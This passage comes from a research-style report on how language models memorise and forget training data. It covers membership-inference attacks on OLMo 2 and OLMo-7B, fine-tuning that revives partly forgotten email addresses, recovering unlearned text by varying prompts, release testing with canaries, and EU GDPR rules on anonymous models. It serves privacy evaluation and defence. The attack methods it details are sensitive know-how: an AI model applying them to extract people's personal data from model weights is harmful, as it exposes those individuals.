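Huang and colleagues also tested single exposures directly. They inserted a sequence into one batch, continued training Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights for 200 steps, and checked every 10 steps how many of the sequence's tokens the model could reproduce. They took the 16 sequences from material published after Pythia's data was collected, and used a shuffled copy of each as text without structure.

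Recital was longest 25 to 100 steps after the exposure and got shorter as the batch size increased. With 128 sequences per batch, the larger model recited only about 12 tokens of the original sequences at its peak. It recited about 5 tokens of the shuffled sequences at every batch size.

The conditions favoured memorisation. The planted text's 224 tokens made up 1/128 of their batch, but would make up about 1/9,400 of a real Pythia batch. The learning rate was about twice Pythia's. The optimiser also started without its running averages, which, as Huang and colleagues note, gives the first few batches too much influence. A model should therefore be able to recite even less after ordinary pretraining.

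Sixteen sequences are too few to rule out rare cases, however. If a model could memorise 1% of texts after one exposure, a random sample of 16 would contain none of them about 85% of the time. The runs were also too short to show a passage returning thousands of steps later, as Duan and colleagues report. The experiment shows that a model does not normally recite a text it has seen once. The frequency counts show that many texts that seem to have been seen once were seen more often. Duan and colleagues show that a recital test at one checkpoint misses texts that a neighbouring checkpoint would produce, but their evidence does not show that the model learned those texts from a single exposure.

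### Cycles of reciting and forgetting

Leybzon and Kervadec (2024), in *Learning, Forgetting, Remembering*, found the same flickering on a larger scale. They took the first 64 tokens of about 1.2 million documents in OLMo-7B's training data and tested 112 checkpoints from across the training run on them. A sequence counted as memorised if the model, given the first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly.

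The final model had memorised 26,423 sequences (2.19%), but at least one checkpoint had memorised 44,559. Testing only the final model would find just 59% of the sequences that some checkpoint could reproduce. Many sequences were memorised during 15 to 20 separate periods of training. At the checkpoint three quarters of the way through training, the model reproduced 4,722 sequences that it had failed to reproduce at the previous checkpoint, and all but 129 had been memorised before. By the next checkpoint it had forgotten 4,538 sequences, and all but 102 were memorised again later.

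Sometimes the model got only a word or two wrong in between, and sometimes it produced quite different text before returning to the original.

Leybzon and Kervadec find it puzzling that forgotten examples return, and they leave the cause open. Another exposure seemed the only likely explanation, but removing duplicates shrank their sample by only 0.2%. However, they looked for duplicates only within the sample, which holds about 77 million tokens from a run of nearly 2.5 trillion, so almost all copies of a sampled text would lie outside it.

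The timing of the first recitals also suggests that the model was reciting duplicated or predictable text. A checkpoint from the first 6% of training had already output half of the sequences that the final model recited. If the data came in random order and each text occurred once, the model would have trained on only about 6% of those sequences by then, so it would have recited at least 44% of them before training on them.

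An experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests how a model could recite a forgotten passage again without seeing a new copy or keeping a hidden memory of it. They trained a model with 160 million weights on planted sequences until it could recite them, then gave the same prompts to a control model that had never seen the sequences. The control predicted about a quarter of the recited tokens correctly. Recitation therefore combines tokens the model remembers with tokens it can predict without having seen the sequence. As the model's general skill at predicting text shifts during training, it can lose and regain the ability to recite a passage even if the remembered part stays the same or shrinks.

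*Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman and colleagues, 2023) found little correlation between what a model had memorised at different points in training, which suggested that models forget and relearn sequences more or less at random. Leybzon and Kervadec later found more stability in OLMo-7B. The final model still reproduced all but 188 of the 3,096 sequences it had memorised by its first checkpoint after training began.

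From their OLMo-7B results, Leybzon and Kervadec tentatively recommend putting sensitive data in the middle of training. Wei and colleagues' experiments support putting it early, and they are better evidence because they varied when the same texts appeared in training. The stable early core in OLMo-7B probably consists largely of common or easily predicted text, so it is weak evidence of how long a rare private document lasts. Leybzon and Kervadec say that only randomised experiments could confirm their advice.

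### What a controlled run adds

The OLMo 2 experiment addresses both difficulties, because Banaei and colleagues assigned documents at random and screened them for earlier copies. The average trace faded to about a fifth of its peak after enough further training, which conflicts with the idea that the trace of a text seen once generally settles at a stable level.

The trace left in OLMo 2 was a small and shrinking difference in loss. It was far too small for the model to recite the example, as Huang and colleagues' results would suggest, but it was still measurable. A model can therefore fail an extraction test and still contain a real trace of the example, as Duan and colleagues maintain.

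A few exceptions can also go unnoticed in an average, such as the rare memorised sequences that Eichin and colleagues studied. However, they too selected texts that the final model could recite.

Applying the noise test to randomly planted documents would settle more of the dispute. A researcher would choose the documents before seeing any output, then add the same noise to the trained model and its control. Planted documents and their held-out partners would get the same number of attempts, because the best of 200 attempts will look better than a single attempt on almost any text. If noise improved recital of the planted documents more than that of their partners, and only in the model trained on them, the extra recovery would have to come from that training.

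### What post-training leaves behind

Developers usually turn a pretrained model into an assistant through several further stages of training, which might erase what remains of a document seen once. Banaei and colleagues tested this by running OLMo 2's full official recipe for these stages on both the model with the planted documents and its control, with the same data, order and random seeds. The recipe starts with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the model to favour the better of two answers, and two stages of reinforcement learning reward answers that pass a program's check.

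| Stage | Average trace (nats per token) | Share of the trace before post-training | AUC | Documents caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 0.0221 | 100% | 0.767 | 3.8% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.0155 | 70% | 0.731 | 3.7% |
| After DPO | 0.0199 | 90% | 0.708 | 4.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.0196 | 89% | 0.697 | 4.7% |

The last row corresponds to the released OLMo 2 1B Instruct model, which retained nearly nine tenths of the average trace and about three quarters of the attack's AUC advantage over guessing.

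The trace shrank during supervised fine-tuning and grew back during DPO, so a trace can recover without a new exposure. The documents did not become easier to tell apart overall, because the differences between pairs of documents grew faster than the average trace. The ratio of the average trace to these differences fell at every stage, from 0.71 before post-training to 0.55 at the end. DPO may have magnified differences in log-probability of every kind.

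Post-training also changed which documents were most detectable. The correlation between a pair's effect before and after post-training was 0.59 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.34 after DPO and 0.32 at the end of post-training. At 0.32, the earlier measurement accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the later one, although noise in both must lower the correlation somewhat. StackExchange posts, the easiest documents to detect beforehand, fell from an AUC of 0.962 to 0.745, while full arXiv papers rose slightly, from 0.718 to 0.737. The most detectable documents in a pretrained model are therefore a poor guide to the most detectable ones in the assistant built from it.

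### Fine-tuning that revives associations

An attacker who can fine-tune a model may be able to make a partly forgotten training example easier to detect. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this using models that had learned pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron emails and had then been trained on unrelated text. After the unrelated training, direct questions retrieved fewer of the addresses. A short round of fine-tuning that used no real private records made some of them retrievable again.

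Fine-tuning GPT-2 Medium raised the number of target addresses recovered from 42 of 100 to an average of 63. Across six models with up to about 4 billion weights, the gain ranged from 6 to 21 points. The gain persisted, at about 15 points for GPT-2 Medium, when the fine-tuning involved none of the people whose addresses were being tested and none of the correct answers.

As a control, Li and colleagues applied the same weight changes to a matched model that had never trained on the 100 target pairs. Its recovery rate was 13% both before and after, so the fine-tuning could not by itself have taught the model the answers or a better way to guess them. The gain in the original model depended on its earlier exposure to the pairs.

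The 13% also shows that some of the addresses are guessable, since a work address often contains the person's name. The exposed model started well above that, at 42%, so direct questions could still detect a trace before the fine-tuning began. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker can amplify a partly faded trace, but not that anyone can revive one that has fallen to chance. Testing that would require a starting point close to 13%.

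Recovery weakened sharply when Li and colleagues replaced the real pairs with random ones, whose answers follow no pattern. Fine-tuning seems to help most when the model can fill gaps in what it remembers with predictable tokens, as it does when reciting a text. Passwords and account numbers are much less predictable than email addresses. The result does not prove that random secrets are safe, because a different method might recover them.

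Li and colleagues also applied the fine-tuning to models that had undergone deliberate unlearning, in which training pushes a model away from chosen answers. The fine-tuning barely changed the recovery rate, which went from 71.0% to 71.3% in models with moderate unlearning and stayed at 32.0% in models with a stronger version. Deliberately unlearned examples may therefore be harder to revive this way than examples forgotten through ordinary training on other data, although most of the addresses were still easy to retrieve after moderate unlearning, even before the fine-tuning.

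Text that a model appears to have unlearned can sometimes be recovered by changing the prompt. Huang and colleagues applied three unlearning methods to GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model, and then varied the prompts by moving their boundaries or swapping in similar words. For two of the methods, the share of 50-token passages that the model could still reproduce in full rose from 22% to 56%. Part of the rise must come from taking the best result over about a thousand prompts per passage, but testing with only the original prompts clearly underestimated how much the model retained.

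In *REMIND*, Cohen, Nemcovesky and Mendelson (2025) found that unlearning can leave a trace that identifies the unlearned text. The losses on unlearned texts overlapped with those on other texts, but they changed unusually little when the researchers replaced some words with similar ones. A classifier that used the losses on these variants identified unlearned text better than tests that used only the original wording. Ordinary forgetting does not target a particular text, so it may not leave the same trace, but when a test has found nothing, measuring the loss on reworded versions as well takes little extra compute.

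## Deciding when training data is no longer privacy-sensitive

A decay curve helps a developer plan a training run, but it can't show on its own that a model is safe to release. It describes many examples under one attack, while a release decision has to account for particular people and anyone who might attack the released weights. Going from the curve to a decision takes six steps. The OLMo 2 experiment provides enough figures to work through most of them, and based on those figures the model would fail a fairly lenient test.

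### Step 1: Fix what the attacker holds

The same document can pass or fail depending on what the attacker can compare the model with. Converting each attack's results into an estimate of ε puts the possibilities on one scale. For documents that OLMo 2 trained on once, the results at 1% false positives are:

| What the attacker uses | Documents caught | Estimated minimum ε |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint from before the stage | 1.3% | 0.3 |
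| Rerun with a different seed | 3.7% | 1.3 |
| Exact control | 3.8% | 1.3 |
| Exact control, each score divided by its estimated noise | 8.8% | 2.2 |
| The same, with a separate cut-off for each type of document | 31.4% | 3.4 |

All five rows describe the same model. A developer who ran only the main attack would correctly report an ε of at least 1.3, but a better attack shows that ε is much higher. The better attacks also work without the exact control. Banaei and colleagues detected 8.1% of documents, after adjusting for noise, using a rerun with a different seed, which an outsider could approximate for an open model.

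An attacker who knows the full training data and the batch order can rebuild the exact control. In OLMo 2, this raises the headline rate only slightly, so keeping the batch order secret gives little protection when the rest of the training recipe is public.

Publishing an earlier checkpoint can cancel the benefit of forgetting, because an attacker can use that checkpoint instead of the final model. In OLMo 2's final stage, the traces of the earliest documents were nearly five times as large at the next checkpoint after training on them as at the end. A developer who publishes intermediate checkpoints, as AI2 does, has to judge each document by the published checkpoint where its trace is largest. Jagielski and colleagues point out that attacks work better when the attacker sees repeated updates of a model, and their forgetting results assume that the developer releases only the last one.

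Forgetting also gives little protection to someone with many documents in the training data. An attacker can pair each of the person's documents with a similar one that the model never saw, then test all the pairs together. In OLMo 2, such a test on 12 pairs succeeds about 79% of the time, although the main attack detects a single document only 3.8% of the time.

Further fading helps this person less than one might expect. The number of documents an attacker needs grows with the inverse square of the trace. Assuming the differences between documents stayed the same, the attacker would need about 50 posts if the trace halved and about 310 if it shrank to a fifth of its size. Plenty of forum users have written that many.

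These numbers assume a close reference and well-matched comparison texts. One person's posts resemble each other, so the comparison texts should come from similar writers. Otherwise the test may detect a writing style that the model predicts well, whether or not the model was trained on that person's posts.

### Step 2: Find each item's last exposure

The time since exposure starts when the model last trained on an item or a near-copy of it. When Banaei and colleagues inserted arXiv papers as LaTeX source, the trace on the PDF text of the same papers was about 35% as large as on the LaTeX text (95% confidence interval 10% to 53%). Edited versions of Wikipedia pages that OLMo 2 had already trained on were very easy to detect after one more exposure (AUC 0.950).

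Wei and colleagues trained models on reworded versions of their invented biographies and could still recover personal details. With many copies, an attacker who knew only a person's name could extract more details from the 8-billion-weight model trained on paraphrases than from the one trained on identical copies.

A search for exact matches will therefore often date the last exposure too early. Even the OLMo 2 experiment searched only for long matching passages. Also searching for names, email addresses and account numbers would catch reworded copies. The search also has to include the fine-tuning data.

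Even when the date is known, a rule such as "safe after 5,000 updates" fails if the learning rate falls during training. In OLMo 2, a document inserted at update 17,000 has 6,852 updates after it, so it would count as safe. But the learning rates over those updates add up to only about 0.07, a total that a document inserted at update 2,000 reaches in about 1,100 updates. A developer could even meet the rule by running 5,000 updates at a learning rate close to zero, which would leave the weights almost unchanged.

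The learning rate summed over the steps since an example was last seen predicts its detectability better than the number of steps does, but the total needed for the example to become undetectable varies with the model and the text. A curve of how detectability falls after the last exposure is most useful for planning the training run. The decision to stop treating data as privacy-sensitive should depend on the results of an attack on the finished model.

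### Step 3: Attack worst-case canaries at the release checkpoint

The canaries should be at least as exposed as the most exposed real item. If step 2 turns up an email address with eight copies, some canaries need at least eight copies, with the last one seen as late in training as the address's last copy. Some canaries should also be groups of a dozen documents about the same invented person, since tests on single documents would miss the risk to prolific writers.

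The test has to use the exact weights that the developer plans to release, including any averaging of checkpoints, with a control from the same training step. Running several attacks takes little compute compared with training, but the effect of combining them is hard to predict. In OLMo 2, adding the Min-K% score to the main attack raised its detection rate from 3.8% to 5.0% and its AUC from 0.767 to 0.816, but adding Min-K%++ lowered the AUC to 0.665.

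The attacker should also get a long passage of text. For arXiv papers of at least 4,096 tokens, the attack had an AUC of 0.587 when it used only the first 16 tokens and 0.726 when it used the first 4,096. Using text beyond that barely raised the AUC.

### Step 4: Set a threshold and a confidence interval

No experiment can determine how much leakage is acceptable, so the developer has to choose a limit and defend it. An ε of 1, for example, allows an attack to identify at most 2.7% of training documents while wrongly flagging 1% of other documents. This limit is not strict, because if an attacker starts with even odds that each document was in the training data, up to 73% of the documents flagged could be training documents.

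A single exposure in OLMo 2 fails this test. The 3.8% detection rate has a 95% confidence interval of 2.9% to 4.8%, or an ε of about 1.1 to 1.6, so even the lower end is too high. If the interval had included the 2.7% limit, the developer should still have treated the result as a failure until a larger test settled the question.

With eight copies the detection rate is 79%, which gives an ε of about 4.4. This point estimate is much rougher, because the cut-off is the score of a single unseen paper out of about 100. The true false-positive rate at that cut-off could plausibly be as high as 3.6%, which would lower ε to about 3.1. The eight-copy group contains only arXiv papers, so the fairer comparison for the effect of repetition is with one-copy arXiv papers, which have a detection rate of 6% and an ε of about 1.8.

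A small test can't show that a model meets the limit, even if the model has forgotten everything. Suppose the developer tests 300 canaries and 300 unseen texts, and the attack does no better than guessing, flagging about three of each. Counts that small are compatible with an ε of up to roughly 1.6. If the attack flagged the same share of 3,000 canaries and 3,000 unseen texts, the result would rule out an ε above about 0.5. Both figures apply only to the attack the developer ran.

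### Step 5: Retest after fine-tuning

A detection result from the pretrained model does not carry over to the assistant built from it. After OLMo 2's full post-training recipe, the detection rate for documents seen once went from 3.8% to 4.7%, which puts ε at about 1.5. The increase is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that post-training lowered the rate, as a developer might hope. When Banaei and colleagues included documents with repeated exposure, the rate rose from 7.3% to 9.1%.

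A developer who releases a model's weights also has to consider that other people may fine-tune it, which can make partly forgotten training examples easier to extract. A sensible check before release is to fine-tune a copy of the model on harmless text in the same format as the sensitive data, then repeat the attacks on the canaries.

### Step 6: Deal with data that fails

The most reliable fix is to return to a checkpoint from before the first exposure and train again without the data. The amount of retraining depends on when that exposure happened. OLMo 2 1B trained on 4 trillion tokens before its final stage of 50 billion, so repeating the final stage would add about 1.2% to the total. A document first seen at update 20,000 of that stage would require repeating about 8 billion tokens, while one from the start of pretraining would require repeating almost the entire run.

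Deliberate unlearning takes less computation, but it can create new leaks. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks and defences across ten unlearning methods. An attacker with copies of the model from before and after unlearning can compare them to work out what the developer removed. Removing some examples can also make the remaining ones easier to detect. Fine-tuning an unlearned model exposed more than quantising it, which means storing its weights at lower precision. The defences were generally not robust.

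A developer can also keep the weights private, which prevents attacks that need them. Filtering the model's outputs gives weaker protection, because it doesn't stop someone who has the weights.

### What it costs to prevent the problem

Several remedies apply before or during the next training run, and none of them covers everyone.

Training on sensitive data early takes almost no extra computing, but the developer has to know which data are sensitive. It also shifts the risk to other data. If medical records go first, other people's text goes last, and Jagielski and colleagues describe the privacy of early examples as coming "at the expense of examples seen later". Ending the run with text that is not about identifiable people would avoid this, but the model may get worse, because developers usually save their highest-quality data for the end. Ordering the data within OLMo 2's final stage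 would have achieved very little, because early and late documents had similar traces when the stage ended.

Wei and colleagues' 8-billion-weight model memorised less when they trained it on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, but this took five times as much training. The extra text also contains more people's data, and the last examples still have no later training to erase them.

Deduplication probably gives the most protection for the effort. Cutting eight copies of an arXiv paper to one would have lowered the detection rate in OLMo 2 from 79% to about 6%. The developer needs a searchable index of the training data, and deduplication will miss paraphrases and details spread across different documents. It also doesn't protect a person who wrote 300 different posts.

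Developers can train a model on a stretch of clean text before release to weaken the traces of earlier examples. The clean text has to be plentiful and varied, and the learning rate has to stay high enough to disturb those traces, which conflicts with the usual practice of lowering the rate to zero at the end of training. The stretch may also have to be long, since OLMo-7B kept part of its advantage on contaminated benchmark questions even after about 105 billion tokens of clean text. The clean text also becomes the last data the model trains on, so the people who wrote it may then be the most exposed.

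**Formal noise for the last examples.** Jagielski and colleagues suggest concentrating protection on the most recent data and using a forgetting experiment to decide how much of it to cover. Adding noise is the only remedy here that guarantees protection against untried attacks, but it makes the model less accurate and slows training. It is also hard to decide where in training the noise should start. In OLMo 2, the final trace of a document hardly depends on when the document appeared, so the noise would have to cover the whole 50-billion-token stage.

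The standard differential privacy guarantee applies to one example at a time. Each extra document by the same person multiplies the permitted ratio of probabilities by another e^ε, so an ε of 0.5 per document becomes 6 for someone with 12 documents. An attack's true-positive rate could then be up to about 400 times its false-positive rate. Protecting people instead of documents requires limiting each person's total contribution, and therefore knowing who wrote each document.

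### When the law treats a model as anonymous

In the European Union, privacy law applies to a model if it still contains personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people, not anonymous information. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance on how to apply the law, addressed AI models in December 2024 after a request from Ireland's data protection authority.

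Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if, for any person in the training data, there is an insignificant likelihood both that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model and that someone could obtain it through queries, even by accident. The assessment covers all the means the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. National authorities decide case by case, and they may expect less testing of a model that only a company's employees can use than of a public one.

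The main change since then concerns whose means of identifying people count. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025 (IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI*, 2026), the EU's Court of Justice considered whether the same information can be personal for one party and not for another. As a result, according to the law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), a dataset can be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it.

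The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) apply this approach. The board adopted them as a draft on 7 July 2026, and according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), the public consultation ran until 30 October. Several points in the draft bear directly on forgetting:

- The likelihood of identifying someone does not have to be zero, but it has to be insignificant for every person in the dataset.
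- To find out whether an inference depends on a person's records, one can compare a version of the data made with those records and a version made without them. A control model does the same job.
- Membership inference counts, because it may reveal something in itself. The example is an attacker who works out that a man called Alex belongs to a rowing club.
- If it is reasonably likely that a holder will pass the data on to someone who can identify people, the data are personal for that transfer.

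A decay curve would probably not meet this test by itself. Detection can fall to chance on average while the most exposed person remains detectable, and the law protects that person too. According to the EDPB's opinion, passing an attack test is also evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. Training on sensitive data early can't make the whole model anonymous if people whose data was used at the end of the run remain detectable.

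A curve could still help show that training data is no longer privacy-sensitive. A text seen once leaves far too small a trace for the model to recite it, so the remaining concern is usually whether someone can tell that the text was in the training data. In an example from the EDPB's draft guidelines, an attacker correctly infers one employee's salary but can't tell which of many guesses is right, and the EDPB does not consider that technique effective enough. An attack on OLMo 2 is similarly ineffective when only 0.2% of the documents it searches were in the training data, because more than 99% of its accusations are false. But at a clinic where half of the candidates are patients, 79% of its accusations are right, so this argument fails there.

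Training data would have the strongest case for no longer being treated as privacy-sensitive if the model is internal, the sensitive documents appeared once, long before the end of training, no early checkpoints survive, and worst-case canaries are detected no better than chance. The developer would have to document all of this. The opinion lists the tests an authority should look for, along with details such as who ran them and when. If the authority can't confirm that the measures worked, it can find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

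A finding that training data are no longer privacy-sensitive can also become outdated. A model stops forgetting examples when training ends, but attacks keep improving, and the draft guidelines warn that the likelihood of identification typically grows over time. If that likelihood is no longer insignificant, the data become personal again. The developer therefore needs to repeat the attack on a released model from time to time, using newer methods.

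The classification has legal consequences. According to the opinion, if a developer trains a model unlawfully on personal data and then makes it truly anonymous, the earlier breach should not affect whether using the model is lawful. The developer would still be answerable for the unlawful training.

The EU is reforming the GDPR, but the law's definition of personal data looks likely to survive. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, announced its position on 21 October 2026 in *Council agrees position to simplify data protection, privacy and cyber reporting rules* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council wants to keep the current definition while making AI training easier. The Council will next negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission. The campaign group noyb objects in *AI*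 (2026) that the Council's changes create "massive loopholes for AI". Looser rules on when companies may train on personal data would not by themselves change the test for whether a trained model contains any.

### What forgetting means for an erasure request

The GDPR also gives people a right to have their personal data erased. A model's forgetting does not remove the copies in a company's stored training set, backups and old checkpoints, so the company has to deal with those directly. The draft guidelines do not interpret laws that require erasure, so how the right applies to the weights has to be worked out from the opinion's reasoning. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to it, and there is nothing in it to erase. An average decay curve cannot settle an erasure request for a model that is not anonymous, because the request is about one person's data.

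The company could test whether an attack detects the person's documents in the model, but a failed attack would be evidence only about that attack and those weights. Post-training changes which documents are easiest to detect, so the company would have to repeat the test on each new version, which would require keeping the documents the person wants deleted.

People who test a model themselves before sending a request learn very little from a negative result. The main attack on OLMo 2 gives a negative result for about 96% of the documents that the model trained on once and for 99% of those it did not train on. A negative result therefore lowers the odds that the model trained on a document by only about 3%.

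A training example's trace in a finished model stays the same until someone trains the model further, so waiting does not help. A company that relies on forgetting has to continue training on new text without the person's data, test whether that data is still detectable, and withdraw the old version. An attacker can use the old version for as long as it is in circulation.
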